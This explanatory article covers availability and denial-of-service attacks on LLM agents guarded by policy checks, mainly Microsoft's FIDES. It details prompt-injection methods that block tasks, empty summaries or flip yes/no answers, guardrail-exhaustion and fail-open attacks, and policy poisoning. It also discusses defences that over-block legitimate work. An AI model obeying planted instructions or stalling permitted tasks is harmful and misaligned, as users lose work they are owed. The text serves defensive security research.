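# Availability and denial-of-service attacks on policy-enforcing LLM agents

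## How a policy-enforcing agent works and how it can be stopped

An LLM agent is a program that gives a large language model (LLM) a task and a set of tools, such as functions that read a mailbox, search the web or make a payment, and lets the model decide which tools to use. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom write it to misdirect the agent. To guard against this, a policy-enforcing agent has a component outside the model that checks each tool call against a security policy and blocks or escalates the calls that fail.

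Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets reach only the people entitled to them, and integrity means that nobody without authority can alter data or trigger actions. Availability, for an agent, means that a legitimate user can get a task done in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. A denial-of-service attack reduces availability by stopping, delaying or overloading a system. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's computing bill, whether or not the service stops. Agent policies mostly concern confidentiality and integrity. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) set out what they call the standard threat model for such defences, which lists only the integrity of actions and the confidentiality of data as assets. A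 policy check can therefore work as designed even when the user can't get a task done.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

An agent works in a loop. The program sends the model the conversation so far, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either an answer or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. The model cannot run tools itself, so the program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) separates this loop from the planner, the part of the agent (usually an LLM) that decides which tool to call next.

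Tool results are the weak point, because a web page or an email enters the same conversation as the user's instructions and whoever wrote it can address the model. Prompt injection means planting text in content an agent reads in order to change what the agent does. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to LLMs working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. Narisetty and colleagues point out that databases once had a similar weakness, when attackers typed commands into web forms. Developers solved it by setting the structure of each query before inserting the user's input. Natural language has no grammar that would allow the same solution, which is why much recent work has moved the defence out of the model.

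### Checking calls outside the model

A developer can write the rules into the model's prompt. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) judges such rules by a 1970s test for a "reference monitor", the mechanism that checks every access to a resource. The monitor must run every time, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Rules in the prompt fail all three requirements because they work only as long as the model complies. Checks in the surrounding program can meet them. One example is the hook in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A hook is a script or other handler, supplied by the user or an administrator, that can run before a tool call and deny it. However, checks outside the model can still be bypassed. In three command-line agents that *Ring-0 by Default* examined, the file tool refused to write to a forbidden path, but the shell then completed the same write.

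A policy check tests a proposed tool call before it runs, and the result often depends on where the data behind the call came from. Many designs therefore label each piece of data. A trust label records whether the source is trusted, and a reader label records who may see the contents. Labels spread to whatever the agent derives from the data, and this spread is called taint. A summary of ten emails counts as untrusted if any of the ten was, and only people entitled to read all ten may read it. Costa and colleagues give the full rules for combining labels in their system FIDES. With labels in place, the policy check can be quite short. One typical rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read what is in it.

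Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a conversation influenced an LLM's output, so the cautious approach is to assume that all of them did. Once the conversation contains an untrusted email, everything the planner proposes afterwards is treated as tainted too.

One way round this is to use a second LLM that has no tools, an idea Costa and colleagues adopt from the programmer Simon Willison. The program stores the untrusted email under a variable name, and the planner sees only the name. When the task requires reading the email, the planner passes the variable to the quarantined LLM, whose answer goes into another variable. An injection can still manipulate the quarantined LLM, but it can't make that LLM call a tool.

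### Four responses to a failed check

A check can fail because the proposed call breaks the policy, or because the check itself crashes or times out without reaching a verdict. In either case, the program must then do one of four things.

A policy-enforcing agent can end the task when a call violates the policy. In the formal algorithm that Costa and colleagues present, the loop aborts at that point. OpenAI's guide for agent developers describes a comparable check at the start of a task, which raises an exception that blocks the incoming request. Ending the task is easy to reason about, but it means that the user loses the whole job because of one bad item.

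A less disruptive option is to refuse the call and let the agent continue. In Costa and colleagues' experiments, though not in their formal algorithm, the program reports the refusal to the planner, which can then look for another way to do the task. When a hook denies a call, Claude Code likewise blocks it and passes the reason to the model. The user may still get a result, but any further attempts by the planner take more time and compute.

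The program can also ask the user. OpenAI's guide describes a setting that pauses the run before a sensitive tool call until a person approves or rejects it. The agent can't continue the run if nobody is there to respond, and the safeguard becomes weaker if people stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Claude Code usually lets a call through when a hook breaks without giving a verdict. A hook does not stop the action if its script crashes or the script's path contains a typo. If the hook times out, the call goes on to the ordinary permission step, and Anthropic warns users not to rely on a stalled hook to block calls. A setting reverses this default so that a broken hook blocks the call.

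When a policy check reaches no verdict, the agent can either allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed). An attacker who can make the check crash or stall can therefore get past the policy if the agent fails open, or stop the agent if it fails closed.

### Where an attacker can intervene in an everyday task

Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger of injection with a user who asks the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. Suppose that only mail from colleagues is trusted. An attacker needs only the user's address to send an email containing an injection.

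When an agent with a single planner and no quarantined LLM fetches the mailbox, the attacker's email enters the conversation and makes it untrusted. The planner then proposes to send the summary, which is a consequential action, so the check fails. The email causes this just by being in the mailbox, even if it contains no instruction and deceives no one. If a failed check ends the task, the manager gets no report. If the program only refuses the call, the planner may try again, but every later attempt comes from the same untrusted conversation.

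With a quarantined LLM, the planner never sees the emails, so the message can be sent. But Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct the quarantined LLM to write an empty summary. Every check would then pass, and the manager would open a blank message. A stricter policy could also require the contents of the message to be trusted, but it would block the message as before, since any summary of the attacker's email is untrusted.

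A loop can start wherever a tool result returns to a model that chooses the next step. Text that makes the mailbox look incomplete might lead a planner to fetch it repeatedly, and each fetch would be a permitted call. Costa and colleagues list extra turns and needless use of costly tools among the possible goals of an injection. *OTora* (2026), a framework for testing such attacks, focuses on cases where the agent still finishes the task correctly and the harm is the extra reasoning and delay. Its threat model treats an early failure of the task as a success for the defence, but a user waiting for the report may disagree because the report never arrives.

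Checking an agent's actions can also cause delay. Some agents submit proposed actions to a guardrail, a model that must read the material it judges before allowing or blocking an action. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted content that made guardrails use 13 to 63 times more tokens (the units of text an LLM processes) and made responses up to 148 times slower in complete systems. Where the guardrail failed open under resource limits, the attack also let actions through without a completed check.

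If the agent prompts the user for approval whenever a message is based on an untrusted email, an attacker can cause more interruptions by sending more email. After enough of them, the user may approve without looking or turn the protection off.

### Classifying the goals of denial of service

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, sort attacks on agents by what the attacker wants, and denial of service is one of their six main categories. They divide it as follows:

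- excessive resource consumption, such as floods of tokens or infinite loops
- blocking normal operation
- premature termination of the task
- content hijacking, where the output keeps to a topic of the attacker's choosing
- malformed output, such as a broken data format that other software cannot read
- other denial of service

Denial of wallet belongs under the first heading, and the blank report probably belongs under content hijacking or the catch-all. The same paper has a separate scheme that sorts attacks by which function of the model they affect. One of its classes, "denial of AI service", covers instructions planted in outside data that degrade an agent's performance or availability. In the paper's example, an attacker plants an entry in a chatbot's long-term memory, and the chatbot then talks only about Winnie the Pooh. This is the only one of the paper's ten test scenarios with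 denial of service as its goal.

The classification fits policy-enforcing agents imperfectly because Bazinska and colleagues set out to test models, not the checks around them. They define a vulnerability as a case where the attacker's text changes the model's output or the agent's flow of execution. In the email example, the planner may propose the same call it would have proposed without the attack. Only the label differs, and the component meant to protect the user blocks the call. A benchmark that scores only the model's output would miss this attack.

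### Attack success and completed tasks

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, Slack messaging, travel booking and online banking). Its first version had 97 user tasks, which were paired with attackers' goals to produce 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks the result to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. The benchmark doesn't use an LLM as the judge because an injection might hijack it too.

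AgentDojo has three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without adversarial side effects. Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Debenedetti and colleagues note that utility under attack can measure robustness to denial of service, but it does so only partially, because none of the three metrics counts time or money. An agent that finishes after fifty needless calls scores the same as one that finishes after three. The standard attacks also aim to make the agent carry out the attacker's goal, so they disrupt the user's task only incidentally.

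Even so, an agent that blocks every attack can still fail most of its tasks. Costa and colleagues tested a basic planner, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with and without policy checks. The checks reduced the number of successful injections from 152 to zero. But on the Slack tasks, the planner with checks completed 9.5% under attack, compared with 67.6% for the planner without them. The checks themselves caused most of that loss, since they cut completion from 93.3% to 20.0% even when there was no attack. Reports of utility under attack should therefore include the same agent's benign utility, so that readers don't mistake losses caused by the defence for damage by an attacker.

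Newer models show the same pattern. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which held the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks below 10% without an added defense. Adding an injection detector reduced that rate to 0.0% but cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. An attack success rate of zero can even come from an agent that does too little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but the traces show that the model often put off financial actions when the request left details open. The loss of utility varies with the design. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system that tracks the origin of data through its own interpreter, as solving 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% undefended.

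An attacker can also deliberately cause a security policy to become too broad. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) attacked a defence that writes new security rules from records of past attacks. They planted one instruction to add an outsider to a private Slack channel, and the agent, running on a Nemotron model, followed it. The defence correctly classified the episode as harmful, but then wrote a rule so broad that it also covered legitimate invitations. Over ten runs, the agent's success on legitimate membership and invitation tasks fell from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50. In a second batch, the drop was smaller, to 52%. Performance on unrelated tasks did not fall, and the original injection then succeeded in none of 60 attempts, so an operator monitoring only attack success would not have noticed the problem. The attack works only if the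 first injection succeeds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted it in the settings tested, so the defence had no harmful episode to learn from.

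## One untrusted item that blocks a task in FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, shows how a single piece of data can stop an agent. Its checks are deterministic, so anyone who knows the labels can predict what one stranger's email will do to a task. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

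### How labels combine

A FIDES label combines a trust label, T (trusted) or U (untrusted), with a set of permitted readers. Costa and colleagues order these labels from less to more restrictive in a lattice, where any two labels have a "join" (⊔). The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data derived from several sources gets the join of their labels.

For trust, the join of two labels is U if either of them is:

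T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

For readers, the join is the intersection of the two sets:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A join can make a label more restrictive but never less restrictive, so adding trusted data doesn't restore trust. One untrusted email has the same effect on the trust label as fifty.

### The planning loop

At each turn the planner returns one of three actions, and the loop in Costa and colleagues' formal algorithm handles them as follows:

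- **Query the model.** The reply gets the join of the labels on the conversation and the tool descriptions.
- **Call a tool.** The loop runs the policy check first and aborts if the check fails. Otherwise the tool runs, and its result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read. Stored data that the tool may change gets the same label.
- **Finish.** The loop returns the answer to the user without a check.

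Under the rule about stored data, taint can outlast a task. If the agent creates a calendar entry from an untrusted email, the entry is untrusted too, and a later task that reads the calendar inherits the untrusted label.

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. The trusted-action rule requires the planner to have chosen the call in a trusted context, and the permitted-flow rule requires every recipient to be entitled to read the data. In their experiments, payments, password changes and deletions had to satisfy the trusted-action rule, emails and Slack messages had to satisfy at least one of the rules, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both. The permitted-flow rule in these experiments also rejected messages containing an untrusted link.

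The "either" option exists because people often have good reason to share something with a new reader. If nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send, FIDES treats the sharing as intentional.

### Illustration: one untrusted email among a hundred trusted ones

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise 101 emails about a project and send the summary to a manager who received only some of them. Colleagues, whose mail counts as trusted, sent 100 of the emails, and an outsider sent the other. The agent uses the basic planner, which reads everything directly and keeps one label for the whole conversation.

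After the hundred colleagues' emails, the trust label is still T. The outsider's email makes it T ⊔ U = U. When the planner proposes to send the summary, the trusted-action rule fails. The permitted-flow rule also fails, because the manager is not permitted to read all the emails. The check therefore blocks the message even under the lenient "either" policy.

The outsider's email causes the block. Without it, the permitted-flow rule would still fail, but the context would be trusted, so the message would go out.

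An attack makes a difference only when everything else the agent reads is trusted, because a newsletter or a delivery notice would taint the conversation in the same way. It would have made no difference in Costa and colleagues' experiments, which treated the body of every email as untrusted. An attacker's advantage over ordinary junk mail is being able to choose when the message arrives, for instance just before a deadline.

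Microsoft lists this behaviour as a current limitation of the Agent Framework version. The taint lasts for the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly drops the untrusted item. Microsoft is considering narrower labels for individual messages, and labels that weaken as old material leaves the conversation.

### Illustration: a report that nobody may receive

Reader sets can block a task even when every source is trusted. Suppose Nadia asks an agent to combine four documents into a report for Omar, Lena and Tomas, under a policy that applies only the permitted-flow rule.

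| Document added | Its readers | Who may read the report so far |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Nadia, Omar, Lena, Tomas | Nadia, Omar, Lena, Tomas |
| Staffing plan | Nadia, Omar, Lena | Nadia, Omar, Lena |
| Supplier contract | Nadia, Omar, Tomas | Nadia, Omar |
| Pay review | Nadia, Lena, Tomas | Nadia |

Each of the three recipients may read three of the four documents, but none of them may receive the report. No attacker was involved, and the block is correct from a confidentiality standpoint, since the report might reveal to each recipient the one document they can't read.

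An attacker can produce the same result with one email. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients. Suppose all four documents were open to everyone, but the agent also read an email that an outsider had sent only to Nadia. The email's readers would be Nadia and the outsider, so the intersection would shrink to Nadia. The attacker chooses the recipients, so they can exclude any colleague. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that labels inferred this way can be too narrow, because people may have shared an email more widely than its header shows.

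An email example from Microsoft works the same way. If Marco had been copied on Priya's email, the agent could have sent him the summary without asking anyone. The rule protects Priya's confidentiality, but it also makes delivery depend on whom each sender happened to copy.

### What hiding data prevents

FIDES uses variables to hide only the parts of a tool result whose labels are more restrictive than the conversation's, so the conversation keeps its old label. When the planner later uses a variable's name in a tool call, FIDES substitutes the contents along with their original label, so a call chosen in a trusted context can carry an untrusted argument.

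In the first illustration, FIDES would hide only the outsider's email, and the quarantined LLM could summarise it. The experiments use a version of the trusted-action rule that ignores the labels on a call's arguments, so the message would pass and the outsider could no longer block the task just by sending an email.

This works for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, where the same sequence of tool calls is right whatever the data contains. Examples include forwarding three emails and, if a quarantined LLM is available, summarising them. Each query to the quarantined LLM adds a turn, which increases delay and token use.

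Hiding helps much less in the second illustration. A variable keeps its reader set, so Nadia would still be the only permitted reader of a report built from the four documents. If the policy also accepted a trusted context, hiding would help indirectly by keeping the context trusted. In the experiments, FIDES created variables only for untrusted data and left confidential data visible to the planner.

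### What survives once the planner inspects the data

In some tasks, the next step depends on the content of the data. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one. The planner can't choose its next step without learning something from the emails, so FIDES lets it inspect a variable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with CaMeL, where the plan cannot depend on results that arrive while the agent is running. CaMeL's planner never has to decide whether to inspect a variable, but it also can't adapt its plan to the data.

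Inspecting the variable adds its label to the conversation along with its contents. The context becomes untrusted, and every later call that needs a trusted context fails. An email that was harmless while hidden can therefore block the task again once the planner reads it.

In such cases, the FIDES planner can also ask the quarantined LLM a yes-or-no question and inspect only the answer. FIDES labels the answer as a single yes or no, and a policy may accept it even though it came from an untrusted source. This works well against hijacking because a command can't fit into one bit, but it works less well for availability, since the attacker may only need to turn a "yes" into a "no". If an injection makes the quarantined LLM answer that there is no meeting request, the planner creates no event and no check fails. Costa and colleagues left this option out of their AgentDojo experiments because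 few of the tasks needed it.

A planner that reads the text itself can also be persuaded to stop. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes an attack called task abortion, in which text on a web page convinces a browsing agent that its task is already complete or must end immediately. The attack needs no special permissions and applies to every type of web agent the paper considers. In FIDES, the planner would finish, and the loop does not check that action because Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential. An added check could withhold the reply, but it couldn't make the planner continue the task.

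Such text can look like an ordinary message. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted three kinds of text in ten AgentDojo tasks. The benchmark's own attack, which pretends to be a message from the user, had no effect on any model tested. The models acted most often on plain requests from someone in the user's life, such as a friend asking for a refund to go to their sister instead. A model that ignores crude injections might also accept a supplier's claim that the invoice no longer needs paying.

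An injection can also get the planner to make its own label more restrictive. Microsoft describes an agent that sorts public bug reports on GitHub, with automatic hiding turned off. An attacker files a report that tells the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. FIDES allows the read but marks the run as private, and the tool for posting comments accepts only public material, which protects the secret. But any later comment in that run, even a harmless one, would also fail the check and go to the user for approval. Automatic hiding, which is on by default, keeps the attacker's instruction out of the main model's context.

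### How many tasks fail without an attack

Kolluri and colleagues report that deterministic defences of this kind reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% when there is no attack. FIDES's results are consistent with that. The table below shows the completion rates Costa and colleagues measured without an attack, averaged across the benchmark's four suites and weighted by the number of tasks in each.

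| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 82% | 81% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 41% | 45% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 52% | 62% |

GPT-4o's score was 30 percentage points lower under FIDES with checks than with the unprotected basic planner. About 21 of those points were lost before any policy check was switched on, largely because GPT-4o confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined LLM. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, made far fewer such mistakes and lost 19 points in total, about 16 of them from the checks. A better planner can therefore recover much of the loss, but most of the remaining loss comes from the policy blocking actions.

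Costa and colleagues classed a task as data-independent if the planner can choose its actions without reading untrusted data. About a fifth of all tasks fail this test, but in banking and Slack the share is over 40%. Many banking tasks consist of reading a file and doing what it says. Reading the file taints the context, so the check blocks the payment, as designed. With o1 and the checks on, FIDES completed 56% of banking tasks and 54% of Slack tasks, close to the share of data-independent tasks in each.

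The match is weaker than it appears, because some tasks succeeded or failed by chance. In one that succeeded, the user wanted a new password if any transaction looked suspicious. The planner judged a payment suspicious by its size, without inspecting the hidden description, so the context was still trusted when it changed the password. In a Slack task that failed, the planner listed all the channels although the user had already named the right one, and the untrusted list lowered the context's label.

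The size of the loss also depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted everywhere if any AgentDojo attack targets it, so even a colleague's email counted as untrusted. An organisation that authenticates its senders could trust more of its mail and would probably see fewer blocks. A single outside email could then disrupt more tasks, because fewer would already be blocked.

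Kolluri and colleagues object to the comparison because the protected agent has to finish without any human approval, while the unprotected one takes consequential actions freely, as if a person had approved each of them. They prefer to count how many approvals an agent needs, since many real products request approval before such actions, and they built an agent called PRUDENTIA to reduce that number. Their objection is fair as a comparison of designs, but it doesn't help a user whose agent runs overnight with nobody there to approve anything.

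Approval would not make every failed task succeed either. In most of the unsuccessful runs that Kolluri and colleagues examined, the agent repeatedly proposed actions that violated the policy and made no progress even though the experiment allowed those actions.

### What AgentDojo measures about stopping a task

Adding an attack changed FIDES's completion rates surprisingly little. These are Costa and colleagues' results for GPT-4o with policy checks on.

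| Suite | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Travel | 41.0% | 37.9% |
| Banking | 52.5% | 56.9% |
| Slack | 47.6% | 41.9% |

Completion rose in two suites and fell in two, and small differences may well be noise. In the runs without policy checks, FIDES's results varied by around ten points in both travel and banking. Without the checks, 21 injections succeeded, compared with none when they were on, so hiding data stopped most of the attacks and the checks stopped the rest.

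The benchmark results don't show that FIDES resists denial of service. The same fields were untrusted with or without an injection, so the injection's label could not block anything that the policy wasn't already blocking. The two conditions differed only in the injected text, which was not designed to stop the task. Costa and colleagues used the benchmark's Tool Knowledge attack, which tries to make the agent carry out a series of tool calls for the attacker.

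The strongest single prompt that Debenedetti and colleagues tested tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. It isn't meant to stop the user's task either, and the agent is free to finish both. Invariant Labs, which helped develop the benchmark, names disrupting the agent's usefulness as a possible goal for an attacker. To add such an attack to the benchmark, a researcher would only have to supply a function that writes the injected text, and the existing checks would record whether the agent still completed the user's task. The UK AI Security Institute's adaptation of the benchmark supports only the attack that puts the attacker's task first, and includes no defences. None of this shows how often FIDES would finish a task if the attacker wanted only to stop it.

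Even attacks with another purpose can disrupt the user's task. The UK adaptation reproduces results from the benchmark's leaderboard in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the attacker's goal in only 7% of cases, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 89% to 77%.

A defence that reacts to suspicious text can make the disruption worse. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that runs a small classifier on every tool result and aborts the agent if it detects an injection. The classifier raised so many false alarms that the agent completed significantly fewer tasks even without an attack. An attacker could stop this agent just by writing something that looks like an injection. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o agent under the Tool Knowledge attack completed 32% of tasks with an injection detector, compared with 61% without any defence.

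Some tasks fail under attack because AgentDojo's injections overwrite information the agent needs, not because of the defence. In one example from the same paper, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the payment details in the file, so no agent could pay it correctly, with or without a defence.

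## Why these designs exclude denial of service

Costa and colleagues prove nothing about whether FIDES will finish a task, and most other designers of policy-enforcing agents also leave availability out of their guarantees. The reason is partly mathematical, since a component that can only block actions can't make an agent complete its work. It is also practical, since designers judge, for example, that a stopped agent does less damage than a hijacked one. Such judgements are sound for some tasks and attacks but not for others.

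### What the threat models cover

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design for companies in which one component decides whether an agent may act and four others, covering networks, identity, devices and data, carry out the decision. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a narrower design that checks the goals an agent sets itself as well as its actions, so that the agent can't gradually widen the task its user approved. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that records which earlier events may have influenced an action and checks that history against written rules.

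The table compares these designs with FIDES and with OTora, the framework for attacks that slow an agent down.

| Work | What the attacker wants | Response to a failed check | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues (FIDES) | To leak data, misuse tools or raise running costs | Ends the task, in the formal algorithm | Outside the proofs |
| Tallam | Mainly to exceed the agent's authority | Stops the action | Out of scope |
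| Zhu and Wang | To widen the approved task | Blocks the change or suspends the task | Acknowledged as possible |
| Palumbo and colleagues (FORGE) | To get an unauthorised action executed | Blocks the action and tells the agent why | Absent from the threat model |
| *OTora* | To slow an agent that still finishes correctly | None (this is an attack) | Early failure is a success for the defence |

Costa and colleagues name higher costs as a possible attacker goal, but their guarantees concern explicit secrecy and safety. Explicit secrecy means, roughly, that the agent never copies secret data, or anything computed from it, to a place where an unauthorised observer can read it. It doesn't cover what someone could infer from the order of tool calls or from timing. Safety, in the technical sense used here, means that some specified bad event never happens. An agent that aborts at its first step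 satisfies both properties.

Zhu and Wang are the most open about the gap. Their checker allows a change to the agent's goals only if it can establish that the change is permitted. If it doesn't support the request, or runs out of resources while deciding, it returns "indeterminate" and blocks the change. It also suspends the task when relevant data changes. The attacker in their threat model controls the content the agent retrieves, the order of requests and the number of retries, and so probably has several ways to trigger an indeterminate result or a suspension. In their tests, the full mechanism prevented every forbidden result in 48 cases where the agent drifted from its task, and let all 48 harmless counterparts finish. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but the tests didn't cover whether an attacker could hold up a harmless task.

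Tallam defines denial of service as exhausting a system's resources rather than exceeding authority. The outsider's email that blocks a report in FIDES does neither, so Tallam lists it neither as a threat nor as an exclusion. Tallam's design also adds ways for an action to fail. If an action needs all five components, and each independently works 99.9% of the time, the action could go ahead about 99.5% of the time. Accidental failures would therefore block few actions, but an attacker would only have to disable the weakest component. Tallam reduces this risk by letting low-stakes actions proceed before the slowest checks have finished.

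FORGE offers one guarantee that helps availability. Its rules can still block everything useful, but they can't themselves make the check loop forever, because they are written in Datalog, a database query language in which evaluation always ends when the set of facts is finite.

*OTora* scores early failure this way because an agent that makes a mistake often triggers a refusal or a fallback and then stops consuming resources. This is a reasonable way to isolate one kind of attack.

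A similar asymmetry appears in *Ghost in the Context* (2026), which studies how security rules change when software reassembles an agent's context. It treats a weakened rule as a security failure, but a rule that has become too strict only as a loss of utility or availability. By contrast, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, recognises disruption of the user's task as a possible attack goal in itself.

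### What a monitor can enforce

The theory behind the exclusion is older than LLMs. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and terminates the program just before a violation. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program will do next or what it might have done instead, so it can enforce a policy only under three conditions:

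- Each run passes or fails on its own, without comparison to other runs.
- Once part of a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps, which gives the monitor a moment to act.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, informally "nothing bad happens". Let G be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, and σ[..i] its first i steps. G is a safety property if, for every run σ:

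σ ∉ G ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ G

Every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and it terminates the program if it then tries to send. Similarly, the trusted-action rule in FIDES forbids consequential actions once untrusted data has entered the planner's context.

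Availability, in the sense that nobody waits forever, is a liveness property, informally "something good eventually happens". However long a user has waited, the next step might still deliver the result, so no finite part of the run proves a violation. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can obey by doing nothing.

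Setting a deadline doesn't solve the problem. Schneider considers Virgil Gligor's definition, under which nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment. The monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after it terminates the program. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by terminating the program before it reaches the limit, but the user still doesn't get the service.

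The same reasoning shows that denial of wallet is easier to limit than other denial of service. "Spend no more than five dollars on this task" is a safety property, and a monitor that can stop the agent before the next charge can enforce it. Schneider's result therefore doesn't justify omitting a spending limit, though it does explain why no limit can guarantee that the agent will finish the task for five dollars.

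Forbidding more runs can never violate a safety property. Schneider warns that a policy stricter than necessary can have serious drawbacks, and gives the extreme case of a policy that allows no runs. An agent that refused every request would satisfy any safety policy. Each added monitor can likewise only reduce what the program may do, because the program must satisfy all of them at once.

Zhu and Wang's proofs show the same division. Their main result holds for every partial run, whether or not the agent finishes. Under their result about success, the required outcomes hold if the agent properly completes its subgoals and closes the task, but nothing guarantees that it will find a plan or stop looking for one.

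Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only halt a program. Letting the monitor notify the program of a violation, so that the program can try another step, does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. A monitor that can both suppress and insert actions can enforce some properties beyond safety. FIDES can also hide an untrusted email and let the planner continue instead of halting it. Such measures can help an agent finish more often, but they can't guarantee that an LLM will choose a next step that is both permitted and useful.

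### Giving availability its own label

In *End-to-End Availability Policies and Noninterference*, Zheng and Myers (2005) instead analyse a program before it runs, to check if an attacker could control whether it produces its output. Each piece of data has a label with three parts, for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The availability part names what would have to fail before the data could become unavailable. If Alice gives a file the availability policy h₁ ∧ h₂, the file must stay available unless the computers h₁ and h₂ both fail. A policy can also name a power supply or a flood of traffic from a thousand machines.

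Their central observation is that the availability of an output can depend on the integrity of an input. They illustrate it with a program of two lines:

while (i > 0) skip;
send i to o;

If i is positive, the program loops forever and sends nothing. An attacker who can't withhold i can still block the output o by changing the value of i. The analysis therefore imposes two requirements, where A and I stand for the availability and integrity policies and ≤ means "is no stronger than":

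A(o) ≤ A(i) and A(o) ≤ I(i)

The input must be at least as available and as well protected from tampering as the output's availability requires. Zheng and Myers prove that a program that passes their checks has availability noninterference, which means that if the inputs that must be available are present, an attacker who changes untrusted inputs can't change whether a protected output appears.

The blocked report in FIDES has the same kind of dependency, since untrusted content determines whether the agent may send it. Suppose a developer required the report to be available unless the mail server failed. An analysis of this kind would reject the design, because a stranger's email could also stop the report. The analysis wouldn't get the report delivered, but the developer would learn before deployment that the design couldn't meet this requirement.

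Zheng and Myers show this with the TCP handshake, the exchange by which two computers open a connection. Their analysis rejects a model of the protocol because the server waits for a reply from an address that the client supplied and may have faked. Attackers exploit this dependence in a denial-of-service attack called SYN flooding.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Attackers can interfere only through the program's inputs. The computer running the program stays available.
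- The integrity and availability policies on the inputs already hold.
- An output counts as available if it arrives eventually, however late.
- The analysis covers the whole program, written in a simple deterministic language with numbers, conditions and loops.

The analysis also does not have to prove that a program finishes, which is impossible in general. A program that hung on every input could pass, because an attacker could not affect whether it hung.

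The last assumption is the hardest for an LLM agent to meet. The planner usually chooses its steps while it runs, so there is no complete program to analyse beforehand. CaMeL comes closer to meeting the assumption because its plan is fixed.

Zheng and Myers add timeouts for cases where waiting forever is unacceptable. In their example, Alice and Bob each have 30 units of time to bid in an auction, and a missing bid counts as zero. The auction always ends, but someone who delays Alice's bid can make Bob win. Zheng and Myers describe this as trading integrity for availability. An agent that left out any email it couldn't process in time would make the same trade, because the manager would get a report but an attacker might have decided what was missing from it.

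### When stopping is safer

Schneider's result explains why a monitor can't guarantee progress, but not why designers so often leave availability out of their tests as well. The most persuasive practical argument for leaving it out is that stopping usually does less harm than acting wrongly. A late report is easier to fix than a payment to a thief. Tallam bases the fail-closed rule on "fail-safe defaults", a long-standing principle of secure design, and the rule is hard to fault for payments and deletions.

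The argument is weaker once a task is partly complete. If an agent cancels a hotel booking and a policy check then blocks the replacement, the traveller has no room. Tallam's design includes a rollback for such cases, but the hotel may have given the room to someone else.

For a robot, the safe response may itself be an action, such as letting go of someone's arm. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots under LLM control, rejects ordinary mission commands if a signature is invalid, information is out of date or the checker crashes. It acknowledges that this reduces availability when the network, the clock or the checker fails, so it allows a small set of emergency actions, authorised in advance under a separate policy, such as releasing dangerous force or returning to a marked safe position.

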